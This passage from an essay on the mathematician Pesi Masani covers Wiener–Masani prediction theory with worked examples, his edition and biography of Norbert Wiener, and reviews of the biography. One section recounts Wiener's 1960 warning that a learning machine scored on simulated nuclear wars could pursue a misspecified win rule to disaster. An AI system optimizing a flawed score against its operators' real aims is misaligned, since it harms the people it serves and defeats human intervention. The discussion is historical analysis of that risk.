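where the fraction has absolute value 1 on the circle. Masani showed that to split a function in this way is to solve a prediction problem. If one treats 1 + 2z and its products with powers of z as a stationary process, the fraction is the scaled innovation, and 2 + z contains the weights on present and past innovations.

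Bingham calls F′ = ΦΦ*, with Φ outer, the Wiener–Masani factorization, and describes how Vladimir Peller used it in 1990. A density matrix also has a factorization in the opposite order, which corresponds to forecasting backwards in time. Comparing the two factorizations gives a matrix function of absolute size 1, called the phase. Peller proved that the largest correlation between the past and the distant future tends to zero exactly when the phase has vanishing mean oscillation, which means roughly that its average variation over arcs of the circle tends to zero as the arcs shrink.

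### Computing it, and testing for causes

Wunsch (1965) described the Wiener–Masani procedure, and ways to compute it, for engineers in an information theory journal. Reliable computation has been difficult, though. Ephremidze thinks the problem is still far from satisfactorily solved for large singular matrices, and sees most promise in a method that Gigla Janashia and Edem Lagvilava developed. Their method first finds a triangular factor, which requires only the procedure for a single series, and then removes the unwanted negative powers.

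The pair x₁(t) = u₁(t), x₂(t) = u₂(t) + 2u₁(t−1) shows how. If one puts x₂ first, the density matrix is (5 2z; 2z̄ 1), and its triangular factor is

(1/√5) (5 0; 2z̄ 1).

The entry 2z̄ would require future values. Multiplying on the right by the matrix (1/√5)(1 2z; −2z̄ 1), which preserves lengths at every frequency, gives (1 2z; 0 1). This is a correct factor with no negative powers, and it gives the same density. With more series, the method makes such corrections one row at a time.

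A good algorithm is useful for testing whether one series helps to predict another. Wiener had proposed that y causes x if adding y's past to x's own past significantly improves the forecast of x. According to Ephremidze, few people noticed the idea because Wiener expressed it through a factorization that looked forbiddingly complex. The economist Clive Granger restated it in 1969 using ordinary regressions on past values, and it became a standard tool.

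In the example, x₁ causes x₂ in this sense, but x₂ does not cause x₁. The factor also gives the error variance for forecasts further ahead. For a forecast L steps ahead, it is the sum of the squares of the first L coefficients in the row for that series. For x₂ these squares are 1 and 4, so the error variance two steps ahead is 5. This is the full variance of x₂, so x₁ no longer helps. These results do not prove causation in the everyday sense, because the numbers would be the same if u₁ were a hidden influence that reached x₁ at once and x₂ a step later.

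### A quantum spectrum

In *On the Kolmogorov-Wiener-Masani Spectrum of a Multi-mode Weakly Stationary Quantum Process* (2016), Parthasarathy and Sengupta named the spectrum of a quantum process after Kolmogorov, Wiener and Masani. They studied quantum systems at a sequence of times or sites, each with positions and momenta whose covariances depend only on the separation between those times or sites. These covariances have a spectral matrix, as in the classical theory, but it must also meet conditions imposed by Heisenberg's uncertainty relations. For example, it cannot vanish over a band of frequencies. They also proved that every spectrum that meets these conditions belongs to some quantum process.

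For one position and one momentum, let a and b be their spectral densities and c the cross term. In units where the reduced Planck constant is 1, the restriction is ab ≥ |c + i/2|² at almost every frequency. The spectral matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, so the same bound holds with −i/2. Together, the two bounds imply that the determinant ab − |c|² is at least ¼. A classical series with a missing band is perfectly predictable. But by Wiener and Masani's formula, two classical series whose spectrum met these bounds would have det G of at least ¼, so no combination of them would be perfectly predictable one step ahead.

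## Editing Wiener's papers and writing his life, 1964 to 1999

### The memorial article of 1966

Wiener died in March 1964. In January 1966 the American Mathematical Society published a memorial issue of its *Bulletin*, *Norbert Wiener 1894-1964*, edited by Browder, Spanier and Gerstenhaber (1966). Its nine articles cover Wiener's life and work. The longest, at 53 pages, is Masani's *Wiener's contributions to generalized harmonic analysis, prediction theory and filter theory*. The account of Wiener's life, by his former student Norman Levinson, takes up 32 pages.

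Generalized harmonic analysis, which Wiener set out in 1930, deals with signals that go on forever without repeating, such as noise or white light. A Fourier series needs a signal that repeats, and the ordinary Fourier integral needs one that dies away. Wiener instead multiplied the signal f by a shifted copy of itself and averaged the product over a longer and longer stretch of time:

φ(τ) = lim (1/2T) ∫ f(t+τ) f(t) dt, with t running from −T to T and T growing without limit.

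If f(t) is cos t, the average φ(τ) is ½ cos τ, a wave of the same frequency. If instead a coin toss decides whether f is +1 or −1 during each unit of time, φ(τ) is almost certain to be 1 − |τ| for shifts of up to one unit and zero for longer ones, and the power is spread over a continuous range of frequencies. The function φ serves the same purpose as the covariances c(m) of a stationary process, but it can be calculated from a single record. Masani's references include an optics textbook and a survey of fluctuations in light beams, so he evidently also studied the subject's uses in physics.

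Filtering means estimating a signal from noisy measurements, and it uses the same factorization as forecasting. Suppose the series x from the first worked example, with density 5 + 4 cos θ, is a signal of density 4 + 4 cos θ plus noise of variance 1. The noise is uncorrelated with the signal and with itself at other times. The best estimate of the signal from x(t) alone is ⅘x(t), with an error variance of 0.8.

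We can also use the past by writing x(t) = 2v(t) + v(t−1), where v(t) is the innovation scaled to variance 1. The noise at time t is uncorrelated with everything measured earlier, so only v(t) helps to estimate it. The noise and v(t) have covariance ½, so the best estimate of the noise is ½v(t) and the best estimate of the signal is x(t) − ½v(t). This reduces the error variance to 1 − ¼ = 0.75. Waiting one more step reduces it to about 0.69. With the entire future it would be ⅔, because we could then weight each frequency by the signal's share of the density there.

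### The Collected Works

MIT Press published Wiener's *Collected works with commentaries* (1976) in four volumes over nine years, with Masani as editor. He arranged the papers by subject:

| Volume | Year | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1976 | Mathematical philosophy and foundations, potential theory, Brownian motion, ergodic theory, statistical mechanics |
| II | 1979 | Generalized harmonic analysis, Tauberian theory (which works back from averages to the behaviour of what was averaged), classical analysis |
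| III | 1981 | The Hopf–Wiener equation, prediction and filtering, quantum mechanics and relativity |
| IV | 1985 | Cybernetics, science and society, ethics, aesthetics, reviews and obituaries |

According to the publisher's description of the third volume of Wiener's works, the edition was meant to reprint all his scientific and scholarly papers, with commentaries on where each came from and what it led to. Twenty people wrote the commentaries in that volume, including the physicist David Bohm; Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography; Kallianpur, who had edited Wiener's Calcutta lectures; and Masani's former student Salehi.

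The last volume, Wiener's *Cybernetics, science, and society* (1985), has 1,083 pages and a much odder mixture. It reprints seventeen encyclopedia articles from Wiener's youth, on subjects such as "Soul", "Ecstasy" and "Alphabet", and his review of a detective novel. It also prints a memorandum of September 1940 in which Wiener proposed a machine for solving partial differential equations. The memorandum had apparently never been published before, since the edition labels each paper by its year of publication and labels this one 1985. Readers could now compare it with Wiener's statement in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he had recommended an electronic, binary computer to Vannevar Bush before America entered the war.

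It is unclear when Masani began the edition. The fourth volume includes commentaries by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener's closest collaborator in cybernetics, who died in 1970, and by the psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who died in 1972. Unless Masani took these from older writings, he must have been collecting material more than a decade before the volume appeared.

Masani wrote many of the fourth volume's commentaries, on subjects as varied as Leibniz, mathematics as a fine art, and Wiener's appeals for refugee scholars in the 1930s. The longest is a 39-page essay, written with the analyst R. S. Phillips, on how cybernetics grew out of anti-aircraft fire control. By then Masani was writing about Wiener's whole career, most of which was unrelated to their joint theorems.

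### The biography

The biography grew out of an encyclopedia article on Wiener that Masani wrote in 1980. He worked on Wiener's papers in the MIT archive in 1981, around the time the Institute Archives took them over, so he was probably one of the first biographers to use them there. Birkhäuser in Basel published the book, *Norbert Wiener 1894–1964* (1990), in Vita Mathematica, a series of biographies of mathematicians. It has 24 chapters and just over 400 pages. The hardback came out in December 1989, so some people date the book to that year.

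In his biography of Wiener, Masani explained the mathematics in full, distrusted psychological guesswork, and gave chapters to Wiener's economic, military and religious thought. This approach was unusual for a writer on Wiener, whose autobiography is largely about being a child prodigy under a demanding father and lends itself to a psychological reading. It suited Masani, who had spent years with the papers and could explain what a theorem was for, but it left him with less to say about why Wiener quarrelled with people.

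The first page of Masani's *Prologue* quotes the dedication of the 1966 memorial issue, which praises Wiener's "towering stature" and "remarkably many-sided genius". Masani had written the longest article in that issue, so he was not quoting an independent source.

### Automation and Walter Reuther

Masani claimed that the world would have avoided some acute problems if it had heeded Wiener earlier. The claim is hard to judge as a whole, but two of Wiener's warnings are specific enough to check.

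On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. A large company had asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic control, and he had refused to advise it. He told Reuther that small, cheap computers would soon be able to run a car assembly line without workers. He thought the resulting unemployment would be disastrous with industry as it then was. He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or perhaps within two if there was a war, because industry would rush to replace the workers who had been called up.

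Wiener wanted the union to adopt a policy and suggested two. The union could help make the machines and secure the profits for labour, or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed. He promised to support Reuther either way.

Masani added his own judgment that ignoring Wiener had caused avoidable harm. A round table at the 1994 centenary congress, whose proceedings Masani edited with Mandrekar, also went beyond Wiener's letter to Reuther. Its title linked automatization and unemployment to "educational decline", whereas the letter is about jobs and profits and does not discuss schools.

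Wiener's timetable was wrong. American unemployment was about 6 per cent in 1949. A war did begin in Korea in 1950, and by 1952 the rate had fallen to about 3 per cent. Wiener may have been thinking of a much larger mobilization, but his longer forecast also failed. The rate was 5.5 per cent in 1959 and 3.5 per cent in 1969. The warning must have seemed more plausible in the 1980s, when Masani was working on the book. American unemployment had passed 10 per cent in 1982 and the car industry had laid off many workers, though recession and imports were major causes.

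Reuther, at least, did listen to Wiener, and telegraphed within days to propose a meeting. In 1955 he testified to Congress about automation, and his union won payments from Ford for laid-off workers. It is doubtful that any of this owed much to Wiener. The more basic problem with Masani's claim is that Wiener was willing to back both building the machines and suppressing them. These are opposite policies, so it isn't obvious what heeding him would have meant.

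### Atomic war games

The second warning comes from an essay Wiener published in *Science* in 1960, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which Masani reprinted in the fourth volume. It starts from programs that play games, such as a draughts program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that improved with practice until it could beat him. Wiener inferred that the designer of a learning machine may not be able to foresee its strategy. Such a machine also works far faster than people can think, so by the time they understand what it is doing, it may be too late to stop it.

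He then imagined a military staff that trains such a machine on simulated nuclear wars. A draughts program can learn by losing thousands of real games, but nobody can correct a strategy for nuclear war that way, so the machine would depend entirely on the rules of the simulation, including the rule for who has won. If that rule doesn't match what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to achieve what the simulation counts as a win.

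A small calculation illustrates his worry. Suppose the score is the number of enemy cities destroyed minus the number of one's own cities lost. Holding back scores 0. An attack that destroys 60 cities and loses 50 scores 10, so the machine will choose it. If each of one's own cities counts double, the same attack scores −40 and the machine, calculating just as correctly, holds back.

Samuel replied in *Science* that a machine has no will and does only what people tell it to do. In the fourth volume, comments by Samuel and then Masani follow the essay. Samuel's reply does not resolve the problem, because the machine in the example also has no will and follows its instructions exactly.

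Masani added to the warning by looking for a general theory behind it. Wiener had already contrasted nature, which does not change its tactics to defeat the scientist, with a human opponent, who bluffs. In *The scientific methodology in the light of cybernetics*, Masani (1994) defined the military sciences as the study of teleological (goal-directed) activity that involves contest. This definition neatly separates a gunner's problem from an astronomer's. But chess and commercial competition are also goal-directed and involve contest, so the definition would need a further condition to single out war.

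One later incident came close to what Wiener feared. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system of the North American air defence command, and its screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, found nothing, and stood down. The problem was a false alarm rather than a badly chosen goal, but the incident supports Wiener's demand that people should be able to step in. It gives Masani less support, since people did step in. So far as is publicly known, no government has given a learning machine the decision to start a nuclear war. Wiener's warning was a good one, but Masani needed a disaster that heeding it would have prevented, and there is no obvious example.

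### Reviews and rival biographies

The applied mathematician Philip J. Davis, who had taken one of Wiener's courses at MIT, reviewed the biography for SIAM News. In *Modesty Is Not a Virtue*, Davis (1995) called it "splendid" and said that anyone who wanted to learn about Wiener could do no better than to start there. He admired its range, from logic and mathematics to Wiener's fiction and the legends about him. His mild reservations were that the book perhaps lacked a psychoanalytic view of Wiener and that its treatment of him "as an object of adulation" was slightly redundant.

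Alex Andrew, an officer of the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics, called the book important in a discussion for the journal *Kybernetes* titled *Norbert Wiener (1894–1964)* (Andrew, 1991). Mathematicians outside cybernetics also reviewed it. Kilmister (1990) did so for the Mathematical Association in Britain, in *Norbert Wiener 1894–1964, by P. R. Masani*. Doob, whose handling of the spectral decomposition Wiener and Masani had criticized in 1957, reviewed it for the *Bulletin* in 1992.

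Steve Heims published *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* in 1980, while Masani was still editing Wiener's papers. Heims compared the two men's scientific visions and social philosophies at length, including Wiener's refusal to do military research after 1945 and von Neumann's very different choice. Davis thought Heims's book and Masani's biography equally good. Masani's covers more of the mathematics but doesn't offer a sustained comparison of Wiener with someone who disagreed with him.

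A third biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* by the journalists Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, came out in 2004, after Masani's death. They spent eight years on it, interviewed Wiener's family and used the family's records. They portray Wiener as a tormented manic-depressive whom the FBI investigated in the McCarthy years. They also explain why he suddenly broke with the neuroscientists Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Jerome Lettvin. Davis (2005), in *The Inner Turbulence of Genius*, believed no one had explained the break in print before. Davis recommended Masani for formulas and theorems, Heims for the comparison with von Neumann, and Conway and Siegelman for the "flesh-and-blood" man.

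That last point best shows the weakness of Masani's method. The break ended one of the main collaborations in early cybernetics, so it mattered as much to Wiener's scientific life as to his private one. Masani's avoidance of speculation about motives made such an event easy to pass over, and his admiration for Wiener gave him little reason to look for it. He also had less access than Conway and Siegelman, who had the family's help.

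Masani's closeness to Wiener distorted his judgment less in mathematics, where he had scrupulously credited rivals such as Zasukhin. His admiration shows more in his large claims about Wiener's social thought, which could not be tested by mathematical proof.

### The centenary and the late essays

MIT marked the centenary of Wiener's birth with a symposium in October 1994, and Michigan State University held a centenary congress from 27 November to 3 December. The congress papers fill 566 pages in Mandrekar and Masani's *Proceedings of the Norbert Wiener Centenary Congress, 1994* (1997). The stated aim was to bring out the "depth and strong coherence of thought" in Wiener's legacy and to show how current research continued it.

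The programme follows Masani's view of Wiener quite closely. It begins with statistical physics and harmonic analysis, and includes sessions on artificial limbs and on Leibniz, J. B. S. Haldane and the nature of mind. Masani had discussed the last three together in his 1985 commentaries. His own paper was on the future of cybernetics.

He was worried about that future. *The Illusion that Man Constructs Reality* (Masani, 1992) attacks constructivism, the doctrine that people build the reality they know instead of discovering it. Some cyberneticists thought their subject had superseded ordinary scientific method. Masani replied that this belief rested on imprecise language, especially the ambiguous word "system", and that sound cybernetics was part of science, which he based on two "Objectivity Axioms". He also complained that constructivism had drawn people away from difficult problems towards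 trivial ones. One of constructivism's best-known advocates, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, had written three of the commentaries in the fourth volume of Masani's own edition of Wiener's papers.

In his 1994 essay on scientific method, Masani called "what ought to be done" the paramount question. He placed it outside the empirical realm but held that scientific method still embraces it. The study of goal-directed behaviour can help by showing which actions will reach a given goal and by exposing conflicts between goals, but it cannot by itself supply the goal. Wiener's war-game machine, for example, is excellent at finding means but cannot evaluate whether the score is worth maximizing.

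*Kybernetes* published three more of Masani's essays in 2001, two years after he died. In one, he named materialism, existentialism and constructivism as modern enemies of science, and argued that materialism was the least scientific and most harmful of the three. In another, he took up Friedrich Engels's question of whether spirit or nature is primary. In the third, he argued that the cosmos has to be stochastic, meaning that chance is a real part of it. He also argued that universal determinism fits badly with human life and that no age of science since 500 BC has embraced it. The historical claim is hard to accept, because Pierre-Simon Laplace stated universal determinism in 1814, in a book on probability, and many scientists in the following century took it for granted.
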